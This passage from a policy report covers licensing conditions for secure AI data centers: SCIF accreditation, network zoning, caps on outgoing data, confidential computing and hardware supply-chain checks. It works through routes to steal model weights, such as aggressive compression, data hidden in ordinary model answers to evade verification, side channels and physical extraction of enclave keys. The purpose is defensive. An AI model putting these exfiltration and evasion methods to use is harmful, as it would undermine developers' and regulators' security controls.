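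A frontier developer without classified work would fail at the first step, as it would with the Defense Department's level 6, unless a legislature let the licensing authority act as sponsor. The legislature should also name a single accrediting authority. Intelligence agencies are supposed to accept one another's accreditations when there are no waivers, but Spangler and Adler's *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* finds significant shortfalls in how agencies apply the directive's goals.

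The rules are also changing. A January 2025 memorandum required all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), by the law firm Holland & Knight, described a major revision with stricter radio shielding as already in force. However, the later *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies and that a revision is coming from which existing SCIFs will not be exempt. It also reports that the government withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans on May 4, 2026. Because planning, building and accrediting a SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer, an owner who starts now may have to meet the new version before opening.

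SCIF rules aim mainly to stop eavesdropping and detect entry, so they don't replace the delay test. The standard wall is three layers of gypsum board, and the specifications require five minutes of resistance to forced entry only at certain sites abroad. Inside the United States, responders have 15 minutes to answer an alarm if the occupants lock classified material in safes. If the material is left out, responders have 5 minutes, or 15 if the site has an extra layer of security such as a fenced compound with controlled gates.

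The example's 12,500 running servers could not be kept in a safe, so their hall would count as open storage. Because the hall has a fence, an official could allow 15 minutes for the response. The example's response time of 420 seconds (7 minutes) would easily meet that limit, but the intruders would already have been at the racks for 80 seconds when responders arrived.

### Signals that leak from equipment

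Electronic equipment emits faint radio waves and sounds, and its power use fluctuates, in ways that can reveal what it is processing. The US government calls protection against these signals TEMPEST. Builders can line a room with metal, filter the power lines and put insulating breaks in metal pipes that would otherwise carry signals through the wall. Distance also helps, because the signals weaken as they spread.

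Not every SCIF needs all of this. A certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the plans and decides what the site requires. This specialist is a government employee (Society of American Military Engineers, 2024), so a licensing authority would have to borrow one or train its own.

An AI facility should first shield the equipment that handles encryption keys, because an eavesdropper could recover a key much faster than the model weights. At one byte a second, a 32-byte key would take about half a minute, while 2 trillion bytes of weights would take about 63,000 years. The eavesdropper would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but thieves can steal that separately.

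### What the SL5 draft borrows

Thiergart and colleagues apply the SCIF rules to AI by dividing a facility into Red Zones, which must contain every system with a network path to the protected models, and Black Zones, which have no such path. A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them. Every entrance to it is a mantrap with sensors to detect tailgating, and the systems that process the model weights sit in shielded racks.

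The draft leaves much of the physical design unsettled. *Open Questions*, a list from the same project, includes whether the racks need the full shielding in the National Security Agency's specification or a reduced version. It also includes whether weights need their own rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. An owner can change racks later, but the answers to the last two questions affect the foundations and pipework.

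In the same list, Thiergart and colleagues also question whether accreditation of a facility by the company's own chief security officer or site security manager gives meaningful assurance. Their draft allows this because a private company has no government accrediting official.

Self-accreditation probably gives little assurance. A security chief who refused to accredit the finished hall would cost their employer $4.8 million a day in idle computing, at the rental price assumed earlier of $2 an hour per accelerator. A private officer also can't normally see the classified threat lists that government specialists use. Self-accreditation is useful as preparation, because it makes someone complete the checklist and sign it. For a license, the company could supply the site security manager, but the regulator should appoint the accrediting official.

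### Accrediting the whole hall or an inner zone

SCIF rules suit offices and would be hard to apply to a 200 MW hall. If 170 MW of the supply turns into heat inside the hall and the cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through, removing the heat takes about 4 tonnes of water a second. At a flow speed of 3 meters a second, that requires 20 pipes, each 30 centimeters in diameter, to bring water in and another 20 to take it out. The specifications call for builders to keep openings to a minimum, and each metal pipe may need an insulating break. They also normally bar utilities that serve other areas from passing through a SCIF, so the building owner couldn't run one cooling loop through several halls.

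People entering the hall are a bigger problem than the pipes. If 5 percent of the accelerators fail each year, technicians replace about 14 a day. Suppose an ordinary day shift also brings in 80 contractors. The SL5 draft requires anyone without the company's highest clearance to be escorted continuously by someone who has it. If one escort can watch four people, the shift needs 20 escorts. That is a third of the facility's 60 privileged staff, and they could do little else.

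The alternative is to accredit only an inner zone that holds the encryption keys, the stored checkpoints and the management-plane workstations. At an assumed 15 TB each, 200 checkpoints total 3,000 TB, which fits in a few racks.

| | Whole hall | Inner zone |
|---|---|---|
| Heat to remove | 170 MW | About 1 MW |
| Cooling pipes through the wall | 40, each 30 cm wide | 2, each 10 cm wide |
| Accelerator replacements inside | 14 a day | None |
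| Escorts on the day shift | 20 | 1 or 2 |
| Weights outside the accredited space | None | The working copy in the accelerators |

The last row gives the main objection to an inner zone. During training, the weights are spread across the hall, so the zone protects them only if the chips keep the working copy unreadable to anyone standing beside them. An inner zone also does little to protect the hall from sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues wouldn't accept this design at SL5, because accelerators that use the weights would be outside the Red Zone.

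At SL4, where the example facility would operate, the inner zone is the better choice, as long as the hall around it passes the delay test and the chips can protect the working copy. But building it won't prepare the site for SL5. Holland & Knight warns that retrofitting leased space for a SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it, and that tenants may need the landlord's consent. The license should therefore require the building owner to make the hall convertible from the start, with separate cooling loops, insulating breaks in the pipes, floors that can carry shielded racks and entrances large enough for more mantraps.

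## Network separation and limits on outgoing data

Walls and guards do little against an intruder who arrives over the network. Once the intruder is inside, a firewall at the outer boundary is also of little use, because most of a training cluster's traffic passes between accelerators without crossing that boundary. According to VentureBeat, each accelerator in Nvidia's GB300 racks can exchange data with its neighbors at 1.8 TB a second, and each one in the newer Rubin racks at 3.6 TB a second. A single accelerator could therefore transfer 2 TB, the size of the example model's weights, in a second or two.

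Traffic between accelerators is hard to inspect for reasons besides its speed. Accelerators exchange results in short, intense bursts, which look suspicious even when nothing is wrong. Many clusters also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other's operating system, so security software on that system may not detect the transfer.

The management plane carries far less traffic, but it reaches all 12,500 servers. A license therefore has to control who can access the inner networks and how much data can leave them.

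### Zones, administrators and approved code

The first requirement is that computing, storage, user access and management each have their own network. The only connections between them should be those on a list the regulator has approved. The building owner's power and cooling controls need a fifth network. It needs no connection to the servers if the cooling plant has its own temperature sensors.

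The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management plane, monitoring it where possible and hardening every path to the BMCs. An intruder who gets into an isolated management plane could still reach every server, so the operator should also divide the plane into segments. With 100 segments of 125 servers each, and separate credentials for each segment, one stolen account would expose 1 percent of the servers, the most the sample test for the management plane allows.

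Administrators should have as few ways into the network as possible. In the example, the 60 privileged staff would connect only from workstations in the accredited inner zone, through one or two hardened relay machines that record every session. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust," in which the system checks identity and permission for every request, including those from inside the network. Restricting administrators to the inner zone is inconvenient for the cloud provider, because engineers can't fix faults from home at night, and a company that runs many sites from one operations center would have to staff this site separately or secure that center to the same level.

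The fourth requirement is that machines with access to the weights run only approved code. Someone has to test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the machines do not run unsigned programs. This requirement will probably annoy researchers the most, since many of them change their code several times a day.

Finally, all outgoing data should pass through one monitored exit. A license should set a single rate limit for the users' gateway and the data transfer nodes together, because ten links of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) each would let out 10 Mbit/s. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests another useful rule: the gateway releases a message only if it answers an incoming request, so an intruder can't simply start sending data out.

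The volume of incoming data needs less restriction, but ordinary network protocols send confirmations back to the sender, which creates another way for data to leave. A data diode avoids this because it physically carries data in only one direction. Training data could enter through a diode after screening.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the protected models and for any work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training, fine-tuning and running the model. Researchers work on the outer network, which may include offices in other cities, and send tested and signed code into the enclaves. They can't write and run code interactively inside the enclaves. Experiments written by the developer's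 own models run on confined machines outside the enclaves, because people couldn't fully review so much code.

Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits the rate of outgoing data, because an attacker who took over the software could remove a limit set there. The hardware limit should still hold after every other defense has failed without anyone noticing.

Offices and data centers on the outer network can connect over long distances through at least two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. The encryptors may not join two enclaves. Each enclave has to stay in one facility, and any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted drives.

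This design rules out selling the model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research and gains more from using the model than from selling it. The tenant in the example has customers, so it would have to give them up or serve them a different model from another network to adopt the design.

The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, as the draft acknowledges. Developers can reduce those outputs by removing the model's working notes from its answers, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model carry it out. But if the tenant trained a compact, 20-gigabyte version of its model, a 1 Mbit/s cap would delay that version's theft by less than two days.

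### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's design from August 2026 is only for running finished models. It divides the facility into strict partitions connected by data diodes and calls for mathematical proof that the protocols between partitions do what their designers intended. The proof matters because, even with diodes, questions have to come in and answers have to go out, so an attacker might exploit a mistake in the software that reads the questions. Diodes also don't limit how much data passes through them, so a license would need a separate cap on the outgoing link.

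A few months earlier, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young worked through a similar problem in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). To protect a data center's model from a state, they removed every feature the data center didn't strictly need. This left fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries, very few people on site, and an intermittent service for users who can tolerate delay. In their view, adding controls to a general-purpose data center brings only limited improvement.

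Fixed software rules out training and makes frequent model updates impractical. Limited connections rule out agents that browse the web, and delayed responses make the service of little use for chatting or writing code with a model. With few people on site to make repairs, the operator would probably install spare accelerators at the start and leave failed ones in place. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept these limits.

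Neither design suits the example facility, which trains a model and also serves it to the public. The drafter can still borrow the physical cap, the enclaves and the diodes for incoming data, but must then set a number for the cap.

### Choosing the cap

Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a threshold, which depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. In the example, 2 TB is 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the rate gives the time a thief would need if the weights took up the entire outgoing connection:

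| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

The quarter-size column is more realistic, because developers often compress models by a factor of two or four just to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further, accepting more damage and repairing it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression by a factor of 16 to 100 may be possible, though the tests used small open models. At a factor of 16, a thief could send the weights out through a 1 Mbit/s cap in under 12 days.

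Slowing the theft of model weights gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 5 percent and the weights are compressed to a quarter of their size, a thief gets everything out undetected 79 percent of the time at 10 Mbit/s, but only 9 percent of the time at 1 Mbit/s. The 5 percent figure is a guess, and a patient state group may well be harder to catch. To defeat an OC4 attacker without any detection, the cap on outgoing data would have to keep the full set of weights from getting out for a year. That requires a cap of about 32 kilobits per second (kbit/s), slower than a 1990s telephone modem, if the weights are compressed to a sixteenth of their size, or about 127 kbit/s if they are compressed to a quarter.

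Few operators could work within those limits, so the license should tie the cap to how quickly the licensee detects a theft. NIST's catalog already has a control that calls for exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out, but it leaves the frequency blank. A license could fill in the blank and use the results:

> At least four times a year, testers chosen by the regulator must try, without warning, to move a dummy file out of the zones that hold readable weights. Hardware must limit the total rate of outgoing data so that the weights, compressed to a sixteenth of their size, would take at least three times as long to leave as the longest time the licensee took to detect a test in the past year.

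If the slowest test transfer took three days to detect, the compressed weights must take at least nine days to leave, so the cap is about 1.3 Mbit/s. The cap is higher for licensees that detect transfers sooner or train larger models.

Ordinary operations can use up that allowance. If each of the 12,500 servers sent 100 bytes of status data a second to an outside monitoring service, they would send 10 Mbit/s in total. The security team therefore has to analyze its logs inside the facility and send out only summaries. Backups are also too large to send over the network. A 15 TB checkpoint would take nearly three years to send at 1.3 Mbit/s, so the facility has to use encrypted drives to move the copy it keeps in another region.

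No workable cap on outgoing data protects small secrets. A link capped at 1.3 Mbit/s can send a 32-byte encryption key in a fraction of a millisecond and 100 megabytes of training code in about ten minutes. Keys therefore need to be stored in hardware that never releases them.

Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has publicly described limits of this kind. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the environments holding its weights and can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic expects that rates will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who has compromised much of its systems. The announcement gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to that goal. Anthropic also reports that setting the limits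 forced it to work out where its data was going, a side benefit that a regulator should welcome.

### Serving customers through a narrow exit

Suppose the example facility serves its customers one million tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about four bytes, so the answers alone take up 32 Mbit/s. That is 25 times the cap calculated above and enough to carry 2 TB in about 5.8 days.

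Those 5.8 days are a worst case, since a thief who replaced every answer with stolen data would cause an immediate flood of complaints. To avoid detection, the thief would have to hide the data in ordinary-looking answers to accounts they controlled. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief controls only some accounts and can hide data in only a fraction of each answer. If the thief controlled 1 percent of the traffic and could use a tenth of it, the stolen data would leave at 32 kbit/s, and even weights compressed to a sixteenth of their size would take about a year to send. But those percentages are invented, and nobody knows what share of a popular service's traffic a state could arrange to receive.

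One remedy is to compress the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at Anthropic, describes how to compress a large model's text with a smaller model that the sender and receiver both have. The small model predicts the next words, and the sender transmits only what the small model fails to predict. Earlier methods of this type reduce text to about a tenth of its size without changing a word. If the large model first rewrites its answer more briefly, the result is about 3 percent of the original size. In the example, that would cut 32 Mbit/s to about 1 Mbit/s, which fits under the cap.

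Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method in which the large model only answers ten yes-or-no questions from the small one. They report that this closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the gain doesn't seem to come from the large model, because on six of the eight test sets the small model did about as well or better when it answered its own questions. A regulator shouldn't count on this method yet. Rewriting is more promising, but customers would get shorter answers and the provider would have to run the small model outside the enclave. Rewriting also only helps with text, and a service that generated video would need far more bandwidth.

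Another remedy is inference verification, in which a second system checks, before an answer leaves, whether the model would really have produced it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version that can check after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, it quickly caught the cruder attempts to hide data, but some better-informed attackers escaped detection over 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, the example's entire customer traffic could carry 30 kbit/s of hidden data, about a thousandth of what it could carry unchecked. That is a large improvement, but 30 kbit/s is still enough to carry a key, and 250 answers is a short trial for an attacker who has a year.

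The tenant could also separate training from serving. One enclave would train the next model, with no customers and a very low cap on outgoing data. A second would serve the released model under a higher cap, with verification. Staff would carry new weights from the first to the second on encrypted drives, with two-person approval. This adds protection only for the unreleased model, which outsiders can't query or imitate. A license could reasonably require this separation even where the regulator allows a higher cap for serving.

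### Training across several sites

Developers train one model at several sites because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. This conflicts with a limit on outgoing data. At each training step, the accelerators calculate a small correction to every weight, and the sites have to combine their corrections. For the example model, the corrections come to another 2 TB. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 1.6 terabits a second, more than a million times the example's cap. Combining the corrections only once an hour would still require 4.4 gigabits a second from each site.

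A link that fast could also carry the whole model out in seconds if an attacker controlled the far end. Encryption protects the data in transit but not after it arrives, so both sites are only as secure as the weaker one. Guo and Tomlinson add that long links can expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers may intercept or alter the traffic.

The SL5 draft avoids the problem by prohibiting network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across sites infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which each site trains separately and couriers exchange the corrections on encrypted drives once a day. At 10 seconds a step, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges instead of one. They suggest it only for reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and learns from the results, and don't claim that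 anyone has made it work.

They also aren't sure that the prohibition is necessary. One of their main open questions is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several validated encryptors in a row, and they ask for evidence either way. They doubt the equipment more than the mathematics, since an encryptor can have faulty firmware or leak its keys. Government contractors can use encryptors certified by the National Security Agency to a higher standard than commercial ones, and the draft leaves open whether the commercial standard is good enough.

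Until there is better evidence, a license could allow links between sites at SL4 and prohibit them at SL5. At SL4, the regulator should treat the connected sites as one facility. Each site would have to meet every condition, and the cap on outgoing data would apply to all their exits combined. The link would need dedicated fiber, two encryptors from different suppliers, and alarmed conduit wherever the cable runs on the licensee's land. A developer that expected to need SL5 later would have to plan for a single site large enough to train its model.

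Reliability is also a problem. A secure encryptor should block all traffic when it fails, which stops the training run at every site. Idle accelerators are expensive, so operators will want spare encryptors that take over automatically. The SL5 task force hasn't yet worked out how to provide them. Until it does, a license should at least prohibit letting traffic bypass a failed encryptor.

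## Protecting model weights while chips are using them

Encryption protects weights on a drive or a cable, but accelerators have to calculate with readable numbers because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. Readable weights therefore sit in the memory of running machines throughout training and whenever the model answers a question. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) can read both the system's memory and the accelerator's, according to ACM Queue. In the example facility, an intruder who took over the cloud provider's hypervisors could copy the weights even though the developer had encrypted them on disk.

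Confidential computing narrows this gap by keeping the readable weights inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator can't inspect. RAND includes it among the measures for SL4, so the example facility would need it.

### From encrypted file to running model

A model would reach one of the example's servers, with eight Nvidia accelerators, in these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server. The cloud provider can store and copy the encrypted file but can't read it.
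2. The server starts a protected virtual machine, using a feature of its main processor such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The accelerators start in confidential mode, which stops the hypervisor from reading their memory.
3. The server goes through attestation, in which its devices produce signed statements that prove which hardware and code they are running. Each accelerator signs with a private key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. A verifier compares the statements with a list of known good values.
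4. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key into the protected memory.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the short trip to the accelerators. The hypervisor handles only encrypted data.
6. The accelerators divide the work and encrypt the results they exchange over NVLink.
7. When the job ends, the server overwrites its memory and discards the keys before anyone else can use it.

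Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. Attestation is therefore good evidence of how a server started but weak evidence of its condition months later. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft calls for continuous verification with tamper-evident logs. Repeating the check would catch a changed setting or a software version that the developer no longer trusts, but it might miss an intruder who exploited a flaw in approved software.

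The developer's master key should never leave its own hardware. That hardware can use the master key to unlock a separate key for one copy of the weights, then encrypt the separate key so that only the approved server can read it.

### What current accelerators offer

Confidential computing across several accelerators is new. In August 2025, Nvidia's release notes listed support for confidential computing on its Blackwell B200 chip only as a single accelerator (Nvidia, 2025). By July 2026, the company supported it across up to eight Blackwell accelerators with encrypted NVLink.

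The example model's weights take up 2 TB, but a server with eight accelerators of 192 GB has only about 1.5 TB of memory. If the developer stored each weight in one byte instead of two, the weights would shrink to 1 TB and fit, possibly with a small loss of quality. Otherwise the model would need two servers, and confidential mode makes the connection between servers much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that confidential mode blocks remote direct memory access.

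VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption to a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. One rack would easily hold the example model. But the facility's 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,400 such racks, and a training run would still have to send data between them.

*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack essay by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. It also notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that runs them. A license should therefore apply the same requirement to every type of accelerator that holds the model.

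### The cost in speed

Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance. In its own table, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, averaging about 5 percent for short prompts and 3 percent for long ones. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found similar losses when they tuned the software and much larger ones when they did not.

Tests on Nvidia's older H100 chip were less favorable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two smaller models at Mozilla's Anonym unit. Protection slowed the models by 15.0 and 17.5 percent relative to normal speed. The paper reports 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the slower, protected speed. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of one accelerator, which is a bad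 case because the server must encrypt and decrypt the weights each time.

| Test | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Serving a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra | 1.0 to 7.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight B200s, with tuned software | 1.5 to 3% less; about 15% when answers are short |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a small model on one B200, with unmodified software | 34 to 39% less |
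| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | Steps take 11 to 13% longer; 24% in a lower-precision format |
| Wang and colleagues | Serving two smaller models on one H100 | 15.0 and 17.5% less |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Swapping models on one H100 | 31 to 41% less |

The arithmetic inside the accelerator runs at almost full speed under protection. Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to communication. Each command from the processor to an accelerator crosses an encrypted channel, which increases the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long as without protection when the commands were sent separately, but only 4 percent longer when they were bundled.

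In confidential mode, unmodified serving software also waits for each new token to come back through the encrypted channel before it continues. Asad and Grunseid fixed this with a software patch, and the performance loss on one accelerator fell below 1 percent. A licensee that asks for an exemption because confidential mode reduces its capacity by a third probably needs better software instead.

Encrypting NVLink reduces the bandwidth between accelerators by 10 to 18 percent, and software can't remove this loss. The loss affects training more than serving because accelerators spend more of their time exchanging data during training.

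### Confidential inference in use

Google offers the clearest case of a frontier developer using this technology on someone else's premises. IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports a preview in which Google's Gemini models run on Blackwell accelerators in the customer's data center. The customer's prompts and fine-tuning data stay hidden from the infrastructure's operators. According to Nvidia, the design also lets the model's owner guard against unauthorized access and tampering. Like the tenant in the example facility, Google has its weights on machines in a building it doesn't control.

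Cloud customers can rent confidential accelerators too, but often in small units. The H100 machine that Wang and colleagues rented from Google has one accelerator and was the only type Google documented for confidential use of that chip. For larger installations, Nvidia has published a reference design in which the model stays encrypted until the server passes attestation.

Many designs mainly protect the user's data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, sends a request only to servers that can prove they run software Apple has published for inspection. In 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design meant to protect both prompts and model weights. A regulator should ask whether a product protects prompts, weights or both, since a system can hide prompts from the cloud provider while leaving the weights readable to the developer's staff.

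### Physical access and other gaps

The biggest weakness is physical access. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They also note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected area of the main processor, so an attacker who breaks that protection on an Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on an Nvidia chip.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated such a break in their paper TEE.fail. They used physical access to servers to extract secret keys from the protected modes of current Intel and AMD processors. With those keys they could make an unprotected machine pass attestation, which also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, but the work took far more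 skill than that class has. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

An attacker could extract a key from a server bought elsewhere and use it to impersonate a protected server. The key server should therefore accept only machines on a register of the facility's own servers, rather than any genuine chip of the right model. This wouldn't help if the attacker extracted the key from a registered server.

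The result also weakens the case for accrediting only an inner zone of the facility. That case assumed that chips could keep the working copy unreadable to someone standing beside them, but today's chips can't guarantee this against a person who opens a server. The hall therefore needs locked racks with sensors, and any server that someone opens should shut down, erase its keys and pass an inspection before it rejoins the register. Technicians in the example replace about 14 accelerators a day, so this would affect at most about 14 of the 12,500 servers daily, and those servers already have a failed part.

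Other gaps can be exploited without touching the machine. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker runs individually permitted operations in a sequence that leaks data. They suggest having the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger, pre-verified blocks of code. A research design called Ascend-CC takes the first approach and doesn't rely on the main processor for protection, but no commercial accelerator they describe has an equivalent.

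Side channels reveal information indirectly, through timing, power use or the volume of encrypted traffic. Nvidia's confidential mode limits such leaks by disabling precise timers and detailed performance tracing, but this also takes away tools that the cloud provider's engineers use to find faults. Information can also leak between tenants when one customer picks up traces of another's work from data left in memory or from shared components. The simplest protection is never to let another customer use a server that holds the weights.

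Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the public information as fragmented and incomplete, and its researchers had to speculate about components they couldn't test. They reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security worked, so their speed tests don't show whether it does. A regulator should commission its own testing.

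### Who should control the keys

The developer should hold the keys and run the key server on its own hardware in the accredited inner zone. If the cloud provider held them, its staff could decrypt the weights without attacking the protected area. The building owner has no use for the keys.

People can't approve every key release, because servers restart at all hours. The developer's staff should approve the rules, such as which software versions may receive a key, and the key server should apply them automatically. Any change to the rules should need approval from two people. Adding a server to the register should need a signature from both the developer and the cloud provider, so that a corrupt employee at either company couldn't add a machine alone. However, a dispute or an outage at one company could then delay repairs at the other.

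Nvidia runs an online service that checks the signed statements used in attestation, but a facility that depended on it would need a permanent outside connection and would have to trust Nvidia's systems every time a server started. The facility can avoid this by running its own verifier on site, with reference values signed by Nvidia.

A regulator should not hold the decryption keys itself, even to be able to shut down a dangerous model, because a single office with the keys to several companies' models would be an unusually attractive target. It needs only the power to order the developer to stop releasing keys and to restart the servers. Without a restart, servers that are already running would keep running the model, because they already have the readable weights.

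### Less protection during training

Developers have a good practical argument for weaker requirements during training. With remote direct memory access blocked, traffic between servers has to pass through the main processors over the encrypted channel, which carried at best about 10 GB a second per accelerator in Asad and Grunseid's tests. They didn't measure training across servers, but suppose each accelerator's network connection normally carries 50 GB a second and exchanges between servers take up a fifth of training time. At 10 GB a second, the exchanges would take five times as long and each training step 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as long, so a 30-day run would last 54 days. At the rental price assumed earlier, the extra 24 days would cost about $115 million, unless engineers found a way to hide the delay.

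Training code also changes often, so the developer would have to keep updating the list of software allowed to receive keys. A finished model can run on fixed software, as it would in RAND's secure inference data centers.

Weights are worth less in the first days of a training run, but this is not true of the late checkpoints of an unreleased model, so it is harder to justify weaker protection during training on the basis of value. A thief with a choice would probably target the training cluster.

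A temporary exemption from confidential mode is still reasonable for large training runs, because no one has publicly shown that they can run in that mode at an acceptable speed. The license should attach conditions to the exemption that cover the same routes to the weights. No other customer may use the training servers, two people must approve any administrator's access to the host software, and the rules for opened servers apply. The exemption shouldn't extend to servers that test checkpoints or run them for staff, because that work is inference.

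Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the model spends much of the time producing answers to practice tasks. Protected servers could do that part if they received updated weights often enough. In the example, each accelerator would load 125 GB, which takes 13 seconds at 10 GB a second, or 36 seconds at the 3.5 GB a second that Asad and Grunseid measured in another test. With an update every ten minutes, loading would take 2 to 6 percent of the time.

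### Conditions for current and future chips

A license could impose this condition on inference now:

> Every server that runs the model outside a training run must keep confidential mode on for its processor, its accelerators and the links between them. The developer's key server may release the key only to a registered server that has passed attestation with its debugging modes off. Each server must pass attestation again every 24 hours or shut down. A server must erase readable weights and keys when the job ends or when anyone opens it.

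The assessor shouldn't rely on a setting in a configuration file. Wang and colleagues ran their confidential server with Secure Boot, a check on startup software, turned off, so confidential mode alone doesn't prove that a machine is well configured. Better evidence would come from tests:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Protection is on | New attestation reports from servers the assessor chooses, checked with the assessor's own verifier |
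| The key server refuses altered machines | The assessor turns on a debugging mode, which appears in the attestation report, and asks for a key |
| The host can't read the weights | A tester with full control of the host searches its memory for a dummy model with known values |
| Only registered servers receive keys | Key server logs that match the register and the machines on the floor |
| Erasure works | The tester searches again after the job ends and after someone opens the server |

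Protection against physical attack, and for training across thousands of servers, has to wait for new hardware:

> Accelerators bought after a date set by the regulator must prevent the host from accessing their memory, without relying on the host's processor to do so. They must encrypt all traffic to other accelerators, including those in other racks. They must also run only signed code, and erase weights and keys when someone tampers with the accelerator. These requirements apply to both training and inference.

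For this condition, the assessor would want a report from an independent laboratory that had attacked sample chips with full physical access. The licensee would also have to show that the weights stay unreadable when testers control the host processor, that traffic captured between racks reveals nothing, and that no tested sequence of permitted operations leaks a dummy model. Measuring training speed on many servers would show whether the exemption could end.

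TDISP, an emerging standard that would let accelerators and network cards work together inside the protected area, may solve part of the problem. Asad and Grunseid expect it to restore direct transfers, but the system they tested didn't yet have the necessary support. TDISP wouldn't stop someone from tampering with a chip. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question and warn that buyers have to approach vendors while the chips are still being designed. The regulator should therefore publish the condition now and set the date once a laboratory has confirmed that at least one product meets it. Applying the condition only to new purchases would spare the example facility from replacing 100,000 accelerators at once, but the older ones would need the hall's physical protections until the facility retired them.

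## Checking hardware and firmware before a cluster goes live

Confidential computing works only if a server is genuine when it first joins the key server's register. A supplier, shipping company or repair shop could have altered it before then. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, because intense demand has shortened development cycles. Firmware is a good place to hide such a change, and it runs in accelerators, network cards and storage controllers as well as BMCs.

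### From the order to the sign-off

A license could require these steps, in this order:

1. **Approve suppliers.** The licensee assesses each manufacturer and reseller before ordering. Its contracts extend the same duties to subcontractors.
2. **Record origins.** For every part that contains a processor or firmware, the supplier states who made it, where, and its serial number.
3. **Seal and track shipments.** The supplier uses packaging that shows if anyone has opened it, and sends the seal numbers separately from the goods.
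4. **Inspect on arrival.** Staff check every seal and serial number, and open a random sample of the equipment.
5. **Verify identity.** Each device proves its identity by attestation. It signs a new random number each time, so a counterfeit can't replay an old answer.
6. **Compare firmware.** Software calculates a fingerprint of the firmware on each device and compares it with a list signed by the manufacturer. The licensee also refuses genuine versions that have serious known flaws.
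7. **Hold failures apart.** A device that fails goes to a locked room with no network connection. The supplier doesn't get it back until investigators have copied its firmware.
8. **Sign off.** Someone who neither bought nor installed the equipment approves each group of servers. Until then, the servers stay on a test network with no route to the weights.
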